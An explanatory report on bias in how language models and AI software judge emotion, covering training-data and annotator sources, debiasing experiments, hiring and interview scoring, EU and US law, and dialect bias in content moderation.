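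A rule against raised voices and harsh language can burden people unequally even when it applies to everyone. An employer might defend the rule by saying that it has no objection to anger itself and treats everyone the same, and Srinivasan considers a version of this defense. But how people express anger depends partly on how they grew up. Someone who learned never to shout loses nothing under the rule, while permission to feel angry but not to sound angry may be worth very little to someone who learned to express anger by raising their voice.

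The employer still has a legitimate reason for the rule, because it protects colleagues' interest in not being shouted at, whatever the reason for the anger. Srinivasan also accepts that violence is wrong however justified the anger behind it. A rule against threats is therefore much easier to defend than a rule against an angry tone.

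## Where the bias comes from and what reduces it

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, which produces a base model. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. An emotion classifier also learns from texts that annotators have labelled. Bias can enter at each of these points, and a remedy at one may not reduce the bias from the others.

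### Stereotypes in the training text

The usual explanation is that models learn stereotypes from what people write. If novels and news stories mention furious men more often than furious women, a model trained on them will learn to predict "angry" more often after "he" than after "she". This would explain why different models share the "angry man" pattern, but most studies of the pattern looked only at outputs and inferred the cause.

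*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) proposes the same explanation for image generators, which tend to draw more men when a prompt mentions anger or disgust. It acknowledges that confirming this would require analyzing how groups and emotions occur together in the training data.

Herbert and colleagues came closer to a test by changing the training data themselves. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on 200 captions about women and another on 200 captions about men, with the emotions annotators had chosen for the original pictures as labels. Both copies then labelled the same 1,000 captions, with the person's gender removed.

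| Label | Trained on women | Trained on men |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 79 | 20 |
| Fatigue | 71 | 24 |
| Surprise | 102 | 36 |
| Sadness | 48 | 33 |
| Anger | 20 | 17 |
| Fear | 23 | 59 |
| Disquiet | 76 | 188 |

Ten of the 26 labels differ significantly even after correction for multiple testing, so training on a few hundred examples can change which emotions a model predicts for a scene. Gender may not have caused the difference, though, because the women and men appeared in different pictures. If the women's pictures included more hospital patients, the copy trained on women would learn to predict suffering more often. Training two copies on different sets of women's captions would show how much the choice of scenes matters. The results also don't follow the usual stereotypes, since the copy trained on men predicted more fear.

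Gaps in the training data may also contribute to the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises research by Deas and colleagues showing that the filters developers use to remove low-quality and toxic text before pretraining disproportionately remove African American English (AAE). AAE makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. A model that has rarely seen friendly teasing in AAE is likely to misread it, but this is an inference. Testing it would require training a model with the missing text restored and measuring the errors again.

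### Whose judgements the models resemble

A classifier can also learn its annotators' mistakes. Dorn and colleagues found that models agreed more with outsiders than with AAE speakers about anger, joy and disgust, as one would expect if outsiders had labelled the training data. But models and outsiders might make the same mistake independently, for example by treating swearing as hostile. Researchers could test these explanations by training two copies of a classifier on the same tweets, one with AAE speakers' labels and one with outsiders'. Smirnov and colleagues leave the cause of the higher error rates on men's posts to future research.

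Large language models can judge a text without such labelled examples, but their judgements still resemble some people's more than others'. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on three related tasks: rating how offensive a Reddit comment is, how polite an email is and how intimate a tweet is. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings from different groups of annotators.

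The similarity score is 1 − D/4, where D is the average number of steps the model's probability would have to move to match the group's ratings. For example, if a model always answers 2, while half of a group answers 2 and half answers 3, D is 0.5 and the score is 0.875.

When the prompt mentioned no group, all the models were closest to college-educated annotators, and most were closer to white annotators than to Black or Asian ones. They matched men and women about equally well. The average gap between how closely models matched white and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for models trained further. Since the base models already had the gap, pretraining is its likely source. The gaps shrink when each text has the same number of annotators from each group, so part of the gap comes from differences in those numbers.

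Telling a model to answer as a Black annotator moved base models' ratings slightly closer to Black annotators' ratings, but it moved instruction-tuned models' ratings further away, by 0.033 on average and 0.074 for offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators had rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the instruction raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039.

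Even an improvement can be accidental, because the models rated emails as less polite than people did, and almost any instruction that raised their ratings brought them closer to people. Asian annotators rated the emails as less polite than average, but telling the models to answer as an Asian annotator raised their ratings. None of the three tasks is emotion recognition, but these results are a good reason to be wary of asking a model to read a message "as a Black person would".

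### What later training changes

Researchers can test the effect of later training by comparing a base model with its finished version. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 70B in *Aligned but Blind*. When asked whether "black" was related to negative words, guilt or weapons, the base model agreed 49.6% of the time and the finished model only 8.1%. But when the models were asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the share of stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% in the base model to 91.4% in the finished one (50% would mean no preference). When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the finished model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, so the training had apparently reversed the stereotype in that task.

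Sun and colleagues think the finished model avoids stereotypes only when it represents a question as being about race. They examined a smaller Llama 3 model's activations, the numbers it uses to represent text. In the pairing task, the finished version represented "black" and "white" mainly as colours. When the researchers inserted activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports their explanation. However, a model that represents "black" as a colour may pair it with "revolver" because many revolvers are black. The 91.4% may therefore overstate the model's racial bias.

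*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found a similar split between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. GPT-3.5's stereotypes about African Americans were weaker and more favourable when the prompt mentioned race, but not when the prompt used African American English (AAE) without mentioning race. The proposed reason is that developers filter out and train against open racism but do not target prejudice against a dialect. Training with human feedback may also add to that prejudice. Haq and Saldías cite work by Mire and colleagues showing that reward models, which score answers during this training, often give AAE lower scores than other text.

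Other comparisons give different results. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), instruction tuning generally raised expertise scores but left the ranking of demographic groups largely unchanged. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* that later training made an existing preference for female and Black job candidates about five times as large.

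These experiments show that later training can strengthen or weaken a bias, but they didn't measure judgements of emotion. Running the same swap test on a base model and its finished version would show how later training affects the "angry man" stereotype.

### Changing the prompt or the training

Herbert and colleagues tried four remedies for gender bias on Mistral, again using 1,000 captions with the gender swapped:

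- a plain instruction, "Disregard any gender bias you have"
- a pair of examples in which a man and a woman receive the same labels
- a request to reason step by step, with one worked example about a woman
- fine-tuning on 100 other captions, each in a male and a female version with identical labels

| Remedy | Labels with a significant gender gap, out of 26 | Labels per caption about a woman |
|---|---|---|
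| None | 1 (pleasure) | 3.0 |
| Plain instruction | 1 (pleasure, only just) | 3.2 |
| Paired examples | 5 (aversion, fatigue, happiness, esteem, sensitivity) | 5.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 (happiness) | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 5.7 |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces the bias and prompts don't. But the model had only one significant label before fine-tuning, and 26 tests of an unbiased model should produce 1.3 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, an unbiased model would have no significant labels about a quarter of the time, so a fall from one to none is very weak evidence that fine-tuning reduced the bias.

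The five significant labels after the paired examples are harder to attribute to chance. If the labels were independent, chance would produce five or more only about 1% of the time. But they probably aren't independent, since a person who looks happy may also get the label "esteem". None of the five would remain significant after correction for 26 tests. Herbert and colleagues also used only one pair of examples, and a different pair might have had a different effect.

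The rest of the p-values are better evidence that fine-tuning reduced the bias. Thirteen of the 26 are above 0.9 after fine-tuning, compared with four before, so the totals for men and women became almost identical for many emotions. Very rare labels can also produce such values, but the model probably did learn to rely less on gender. However, a model that gave every caption the same five emotions would pass this test perfectly, and the researchers didn't compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the annotators' labels, so we don't know whether it still recognised emotions well.

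Dorn and colleagues also tried giving models better examples in the prompt. They chose tweets that people who don't speak AAE had misunderstood, and AAE speakers explained the emotions in them. This changed the models' overall performance by about one percentage point at most, but the gap in performance between AAE and other tweets could still have changed.

#### Training a model to ignore the user's profile

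Fang and colleagues trained two small models to stop using irrelevant information about the user. They paired general questions with random user profiles, generated several answers to each, and matched preferred answers with rejected ones. The preferred answers were correct, uninfluenced by the profile and explicit that it was irrelevant, while the rejected answers were wrong. Training on 500 of these examples made the models more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones.

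| | Gemma-2-2B before | Gemma-2-2B after | Qwen-3-1.7B before | Qwen-3-1.7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favour of advantaged users, in points | 5.5 | −2.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Emotional understanding | 53.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| General knowledge | 55.7% | 62.4% | 59.6% | 66.4% |
| Following instructions | 59.5% | 55.4% | 60.9% | 58.8% |

Gemma's gap became smaller but changed direction. On the short emotion test, the model went from answering about two more questions correctly with advantaged users to about one more with disadvantaged users. Fang and colleagues don't report how certain this change is.

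The training may also have worked partly because every rejected answer was wrong, so the models could improve just by learning to prefer correct answers. That would explain why their general knowledge scores rose too. Comparing them with a model trained on the same questions without profiles would show how much of the effect comes from learning to ignore the profiles. The loss in instruction following matters because a chatbot should still use a profile when the user asks it to.

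#### Training on community texts

Dorn and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with Latimer, a model built on GPT and fine-tuned on oral histories, folk tales and grassroots publications. This fine-tuning addresses the shortage of diverse text but not the emotion labels, because the added texts don't come with any.

| AAE error rate divided by the rate on other tweets | GPT-4o-mini | Latimer |
|---|---|---|
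| False reports of anger | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| False reports of disgust | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Missed joy | 4.0 | 3.5 |

All three ratios are lower for Latimer, but the improvement is small. For anger, Latimer made roughly two fewer false reports per 100 anger-free AAE tweets. It was also slightly worse at recognising emotions overall, with an F1 score of 0.56 compared with 0.59. With only 875 labelled tweets and no confidence intervals, some of the improvement could be due to chance.

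The prompt may also undo part of the effect of the extra training. The two models' answers differed most when the prompt contained no examples and became much more alike when both models received the same examples. A company that bought a model like Latimer would therefore need to test it with the company's own prompts.

Developers can also make fairness part of the training goal, so that a model is penalized for a large gap between groups as well as for wrong answers. Pang and colleagues argue for this in speech models because adding a transcript often made the models more accurate but didn't reliably narrow the gender gap.

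### Editing a model's activations

Researchers can also try to change how a model represents emotion or identity internally. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found that language models represent emotions along a small number of directions in their activations. This held across eight datasets in five languages, and they could change the emotion a model perceived in a text while preserving the text's meaning. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found similar directions in two open models after earlier work had identified them in Claude.

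Models also represent the user's identity. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes identified users' demographic groups from their introductions with 100% accuracy, though some introductions stated the group outright.

If a direction d of length 1 represents race, a developer can remove it from an activation h by calculating

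h − (h · d)d

The calculation removes everything the model represents along the direction d, but other traces of race may remain. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) proposes this kind of edit for hiring, because anti-bias instructions that worked in simple tests failed once the prompt included realistic details about a company.

Sun and colleagues instead reduced bias by making race more prominent in the activations. The two approaches needn't conflict. Removing race should help when a model uses it to reach a judgement, but could do harm when the model has to recognise race to avoid a stereotype. For emotion, a researcher could shift a model's activations along the race direction while it processes the employee's complaint, and check whether its representation of anger also changes.

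### Why hiding the name is not enough

The simplest remedy is to delete names, photographs and profile fields before the software reads a message. This should help when the bias depends on an explicit label, as in the experiments where models attributed more anger to "a Black male". But it leaves the wording unchanged, so software that treats all profanity as anger would still mislabel more messages from a group that often swears in jokes.

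Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared the effects of names and writing style. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One used features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and the other avoided them. The first style generally led to simpler and less formal documents. When they also added a man's or woman's name for the sign-off, the name had virtually no effect, so removing names would have done little to reduce the difference.

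Probes of a small Llama model identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. The style figure is so high partly because GPT-4 had deliberately inserted the stylistic features. When the researchers steered the model's activations to change the style, the text soon became incoherent, because the model's representation of style overlapped with features needed for coherent writing. The study concerns document quality, but an emotion classifier also has to process style, and it could respond to "maybe" or "isn't it?" regardless of who wrote the message.

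Stating an identity and writing in a dialect can have opposite effects. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, two models refused more requests when the user said they were Black, but refused almost none when the request was in AAE. The answers to AAE requests were also more negative in tone. The experiment used one sentence per dialect, so the models may have reacted to that sentence's slang more than to the dialect in general. Identity can also show in what the user talks about. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses conversations that never name the user's group but contain clues such as food, hobbies and cultural references.

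A company could go further and have software rewrite every message in standard English, but dialect also carries information about emotion. In the tweets Dorn and colleagues studied, the African American English (AAE) use of "done" for a completed action was the strongest predictor of AAE speakers' own emotion labels, and a translation might erase it. The software could also introduce errors, since Haq and Saldías cite research in which language models often distorted the sentiment of AAE text.

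Hiding identity also makes the remaining bias harder to find. A company can't compare error rates between groups if it has deleted the information about who belongs to each group. The company can withhold this information from the software that judges messages, but whoever tests the software still needs it.

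## Hiring and assessment at work

The employee's complaint could affect their career even if nobody sets out to measure emotion. For example, a manager might give a chatbot a year of the employee's messages and ask it to draft a performance review, and the draft could call the employee persistent or abrasive. A recruiter who asks a model to rate an interview transcript for warmth or confidence is asking for a similar judgement. Other software scores a candidate's face or tone of voice in a recorded interview, or monitors the voices of call-centre staff. Such software is built to recognise emotion, but its score becomes an evaluation of the person once it counts for or against them.

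HireVue, which sells video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' facial expressions, though it still assessed what they said. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the emotion features of its Face API, which had rated Black basketball players as more contemptuous than white ones.

Language models make it easy to judge the words instead. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) note in *Invisible Filters* that these models appeal to companies that had avoided AI because of its cost or technical difficulty.

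The screening software that has drawn the most attention in court is Workday's, and it doesn't appear to judge emotion. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a lawsuit against the company challenges three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, one measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and one finds past applicants for recruiters.

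### Anger and pride in an interview

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether AI models penalize candidates or employees of one gender or race more than others for showing anger, sadness or pride. Such a test would need an emotional and a calm version of the same interview answer, each presented under several names. The claim that emotion bias changes who gets hired is therefore inferred from evidence that models judge emotion differently across groups and that their ratings of candidates depend on identity and style. Experiments on people can't settle the question, because their results conflict on whether women are penalized more than men for showing anger.

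Rao and colleagues came closest to testing pride. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate anonymised interview transcripts from 99 Indian and 95 mostly British job seekers on a scale from 1 to 5. One item asked whether candidates "talk proudly about their experience or education", and neither model's ratings differed significantly between the two groups. But both models rated the Indian candidates lower on hireability, general impression and storytelling. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian candidates and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the others.

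The models detected about as much pride in both groups but still favored one of them. The pride item shows only whether a model detected pride, not whether that pride helped or hurt the candidate.

The preference may not be bias. The Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23, while about half of the others were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. The speech-to-text software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. After the researchers adjusted for features such as sentence length and vocabulary, a 0.44-point gap in hireability remained, but this adjustment can't account for some candidates giving better answers.

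Rao and colleagues also changed the names in 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region. Caste and region had no significant effect on GPT-4o's ratings. The gender results for hireability (p = 0.031) and general impression (p = 0.034) are not convincing given that there were 12 tests, and the hireability effect disappeared in a follow-up comparison.

Another experiment concerns assertiveness, which people associate with pride. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job adverts and had six models rate candidates from 1 to 10. When the advert used assertive language, women's scores fell by 0.82 points, while men's did not change significantly.

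A significant effect for women and a non-significant one for men don't establish that the two effects differ. After an adjustment for each model's average score, both effects were in the same direction, with sizes of 0.448 for women and 0.156 for men (p = 0.072 for men). Assertive adverts may therefore have lowered both scores, but women's more than men's. A direct comparison of the two drops would test whether they differ.

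### Experiments with résumés

Experiments on résumés are much more common, but their results conflict. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, each with a résumé and an interview transcript. They made eight versions of each application, changing the names and pronouns to suggest different races and genders, and asked eight language models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

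The models rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted both when the researchers instructed the model to follow anti-discrimination rules and when they moved the job to a mostly white school district. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the differences were often just a few percentage points in what appears to be a later version of the study, with 11 models.

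Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name. The models had to answer yes or no to inviting each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Out of 24,024 pairs, that is a gap of

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The 13 newer models either had no significant gap or favoured Black applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training reversed a bias that models had learned from their training text. But GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023 in their experiment, and Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite preference in GPT-3.5, though possibly in a different version. They also found a preference for women in other early models, including Claude 2. The difference may therefore come from the task, since one experiment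 asked for a rating based on a full application and the other asked for a single word based on a short profile.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés. They made male and female versions of each résumé for six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Each model answered as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert in human resources. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men.

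However, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as names. The men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", so Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts.

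The models also wrote short explanations that described women as warmer and men as more assertive, largely because they followed the wording of the résumés. If a former manager's reference calls a woman emotional, a model could repeat that description in its summary even if her name has no effect.

| Experiment | What the models produced | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues, 8 models | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women moderately higher | Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally higher than white ones |
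| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Invitation or rejection | Men 1.9 points higher | White applicants 2.1 points higher |
| Gao and colleagues, newer models | Invitation or rejection | None, or women up to 5.8 points higher | None, or Black applicants up to 3.0 points higher |
| Keita and colleagues, 5 models | Salary estimate | Men 1.0% to 2.8% higher | Varied by model |

The results may conflict partly because they concern different kinds of output. A model could select more women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models slightly favoured female managers over male ones (Cohen's d between 0.16 and 0.33), but this general preference may not extend to pay.

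*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports the most reassuring result. It tried to provoke bias in three models by weakening the candidates, relaxing the prompt and adding language about cultural fit, but the effects of race and gender stayed very small. The models could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, so the small effects don't just mean that they ignored the résumés. One open-weight model did react to a few explicit signs of minority status.

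Small demographic effects are easy to confuse with other quirks of a model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and triage in which ties and the order of the options mattered about as much as demographic cues. An employer who asks a model to choose between two candidates should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

### Favoured on paper but misread in person

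A résumé usually contains no expression of emotion. A model that rates Black applicants' résumés slightly higher is responding to a name beside a list of jobs, and it may still be unable to tell a Black candidate's enthusiasm from irritation. Later training can also change how a model treats names without correcting its errors on dialect or tone of voice.

Errors in judging emotion at the interview can outweigh a preference at the résumé stage. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and a résumé model invites 310 from group B and 300 from group A. Everyone stays calm in the interview, but software wrongly reports anger in 20% of group B and 7% of group A. These rates are close to those estimated for GPT-4o-mini on tweets in African American English (AAE) and General American English. If the company rejects everyone reported as angry, 248 people from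 group B and 279 from group A remain. Someone who audited only the résumé stage would conclude that the company favours group B.

Real applications also contain demographic cues that swapping names does not change. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the original applications, the gaps in selection rates between groups hardly changed. Some of those gaps may reflect real differences in qualifications, but some may come from how candidates write and speak.

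Dialect can directly affect judgements about work. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, language models matched 84 occupations to writers of texts in African American English or standard American English. On average, every model associated the occupations more with writers of standard American English.

Judgements of warmth can also depend on how fluent someone's writing is. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compared emails with the same content by native and non-native writers of Japanese. Six models rated the non-native emails lower for competence and warmth, although they had no information about the writers. Native Japanese readers showed the same bias, and theirs was stronger than the models' on solidarity, the most social of the three qualities rated. A company that scores written answers for friendliness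 might therefore mark down a second-language speaker for grammar.

In *AVI-Personality* (2026), a collection of video interviews, observers' ratings of job-related skills varied mainly with the candidates' education and gender. A system trained on the ratings would learn these differences whether or not they reflect real differences in skill.

### Accents in interview scoring

A recorded interview reveals a candidate's accent, even if their résumé has no photograph. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of how models from Google and OpenAI score speakers in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script.

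The speakers read the same script, so differences in wording can't explain a lower score, but differences in pace, intonation or recording quality could. Whether a lower score is unfair depends on what the score is for. A pronunciation test may legitimately measure some features of an accent, but an interviewer should care only whether colleagues and customers can understand the candidate.

Lin and colleagues found much less accent bias in candidate reviews than in other tasks. In recordings of 24 speakers with various first languages, the difference between accents averaged 1.97 on a scale from 0 to 100 when models reviewed job candidates, compared with 8.25 when they gave advice. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Washington study, because a small but consistent deduction can still push a candidate below a cut-off. The choice of model also matters, since the models most biased on one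 set of recordings tended to be the most biased on another (a rank correlation of 0.76).

Accent bias may also affect men and women differently. ANU's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women* describes an Australian experiment in which 153 people rated the employability of 30 voices. They rated women with non-Anglo accents lowest and Anglo women highest, above Anglo men. If a model had the same bias, an audit that compared all women with all men could miss it, because the high and low ratings for women would partly cancel out.

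### The European ban and its limits

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act, quoted by Wiggin, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Marassi's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025), the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, binds employers as well as software companies, and covers the whole employment relationship from recruitment to dismissal. It therefore applies to job interviews as well as staff monitoring.

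One scientific reason for caution, given in Recital 44 of the Act and quoted by Technology's Legal Edge (2025), is that emotional expression varies considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person. Psychologists who doubt that faces reveal feelings make much the same point.

The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. The article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system" has the same limit. Freshfields lists facial expressions, body posture and typing rhythm as examples of biometric data. According to CMS, the guidelines exclude the analysis of written text from the ban.

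| What the software does | Does the ban cover it under the guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Infers an employee's anger from their voice or face | Yes |
| Infers an employee's anger from how they type | Yes |
| Infers an employee's anger from the words of a complaint | No |
| Infers a customer's anger from their voice | No |
| Detects a pilot's fatigue to prevent accidents | No, because fatigue is not an emotion |
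| Infers emotion for medical or safety reasons | No |

An employer may therefore score the wording of an employee's complaint for anger, but not the employee's typing rhythm. A company that can't score a candidate's tone of voice could probably transcribe the interview and use a model to score the transcript for emotion. The studies that found more errors on AAE and on men's posts both tested software that analyzes text, so the ban would not cover it. It is unclear whether ratings of warmth or confidence count as inferring an emotion, even when they are based on the voice.

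*Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives tracking call-centre employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition as an example of a banned use. Lewis Silkin (2025) adds monitoring emotional tone in hybrid meetings. But a call centre may track its customers' emotions, and it might then judge workers by how angry their customers sounded. If customers lose patience sooner with workers who have foreign accents, those workers would get worse ratings even though the software never analysed the workers' own emotions.

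The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could interpret the ban more broadly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also stresses that the Act does not prohibit all emotion recognition. Text analysis may still fall under other rules. Gao and colleagues note that the Act classifies AI used in recruitment as high-risk, which requires formal assessments and continued monitoring.

### Discrimination law in the United States

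In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 doesn't prohibit employers from scoring emotion, but an employer may be liable if the scores lead to discrimination by race or sex. A common first check for discrimination is the "four-fifths rule" of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law. The rule flags a selection process if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

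Whether a hiring tool appears biased can depend on which jobs are counted together. Suppose one recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. It recommends 40% of each group overall, but for finance jobs it recommends Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a study of 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, all screened by one vendor. The researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled all the jobs. When they examined each job separately, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool failed the four-fifths rule for their group. Equal recommendation rates would have advanced 40,000 more applications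 from Black and Asian candidates. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) identifies the tool as pymetrics, now owned by Harver, and puts the shortfall for Asian applicants at about 29,000.

These rates don't show whether the tool treated equally qualified people differently, and the study didn't measure bias in emotion scores. But pooling could hide that bias in the same way.

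New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish the ratio of selection rates. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require employers to address a gap and lets them decide whether it covers them. Only 19 audits appeared in the first six months. The ratio would reflect misread emotions only if those errors changed who advanced, and it wouldn't identify them as the cause.

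The lawsuit against Workday could decide how far responsibility extends to software companies. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company in June 2026. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that a judge called it "odd" for Workday to argue that California's civil rights laws don't apply.

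On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject nationwide classes for claims about race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says it is a vendor that made none of the disputed decisions, and argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. Applicants who suspect that interview software misread their emotions could face the same obstacle, because they may not know whether it scored them.

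## Content moderation

Suppose the employee gives up on the manager and posts publicly: "They ignored three reports from Black staff. I am furious with these racists." The platform's moderation software must then decide whether the post stays up. Platforms usually allow anger but ban several kinds of speech that resemble it.

Anger is a feeling, and hostility is ill will towards someone in particular. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, use "toxicity" for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable behaviour, whether or not it targets a group. Hate speech attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sex, and its wording can be polite. People disagree about the boundaries between these categories. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave survey participants "Stop acting like a bitch and grow up already" as an example of language that is offensive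 but not hateful, though plenty of readers would call it sexist.

| Post | Anger | Hostility | Toxic wording | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's account of discrimination | Yes | Yes, towards the managers | Hardly | No |
| "Get your dumb ass over here, I missed you" | No | No | Yes | No |
| A Black user greets a friend with the n-word | No | No | On the surface | No |
| "I know which bus your daughter takes. Do wish her a safe journey." | None visible | Yes | No | Not by itself, but it is a threat |
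| A calm claim that people with darker skin are worth less | None visible | Yes | No | Yes |

Software misjudges such posts when it treats one column of the table as a stand-in for another. The employee's post contains "furious", "racists" and "Black", which also appear in abusive posts. Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate. The services flagged too many posts that challenged hate speech or used reclaimed slurs, and they missed hateful posts that contained no obvious words. They would have trouble with the last two posts in the table for the same reason.

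### What the 2019 studies found about dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) tested pairs of equivalent sentences on Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English (AAE), scored 95%.

They also trained classifiers on two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. Among tweets not labelled offensive, the first classifier called 46.3% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (language typical of white users). Among tweets not labelled abusive, the second classifier called 26.0% of those in AAE abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

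The problem was not visible in the first classifier's overall accuracy, which was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), probably because the crowdworkers had labeled most of the AAE tweets offensive. If they had misread some of those tweets, the actual false positive rate was even higher than 46.3%. But "hate speech" was a separate label, so some of the false positives may have been hateful tweets that the classifier mislabeled as offensive.

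Sap and colleagues then tested whether information about dialect would change annotators' ratings. Separate groups of workers rated the same tweets with no information about the author, with the tweet's dialect, or with a prompt to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

| Information given to annotators | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
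|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the first row are significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered "yes" less often to avoid seeming prejudiced. Without labels from AAE speakers, we can't tell how many of the changed answers were corrections.

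*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found that classifiers trained on five datasets tended to flag tweets more often when their writers used mostly Black-aligned language than when they used mostly white-aligned language. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. A classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists still labelled the Black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often (2.3% against 1.2%).

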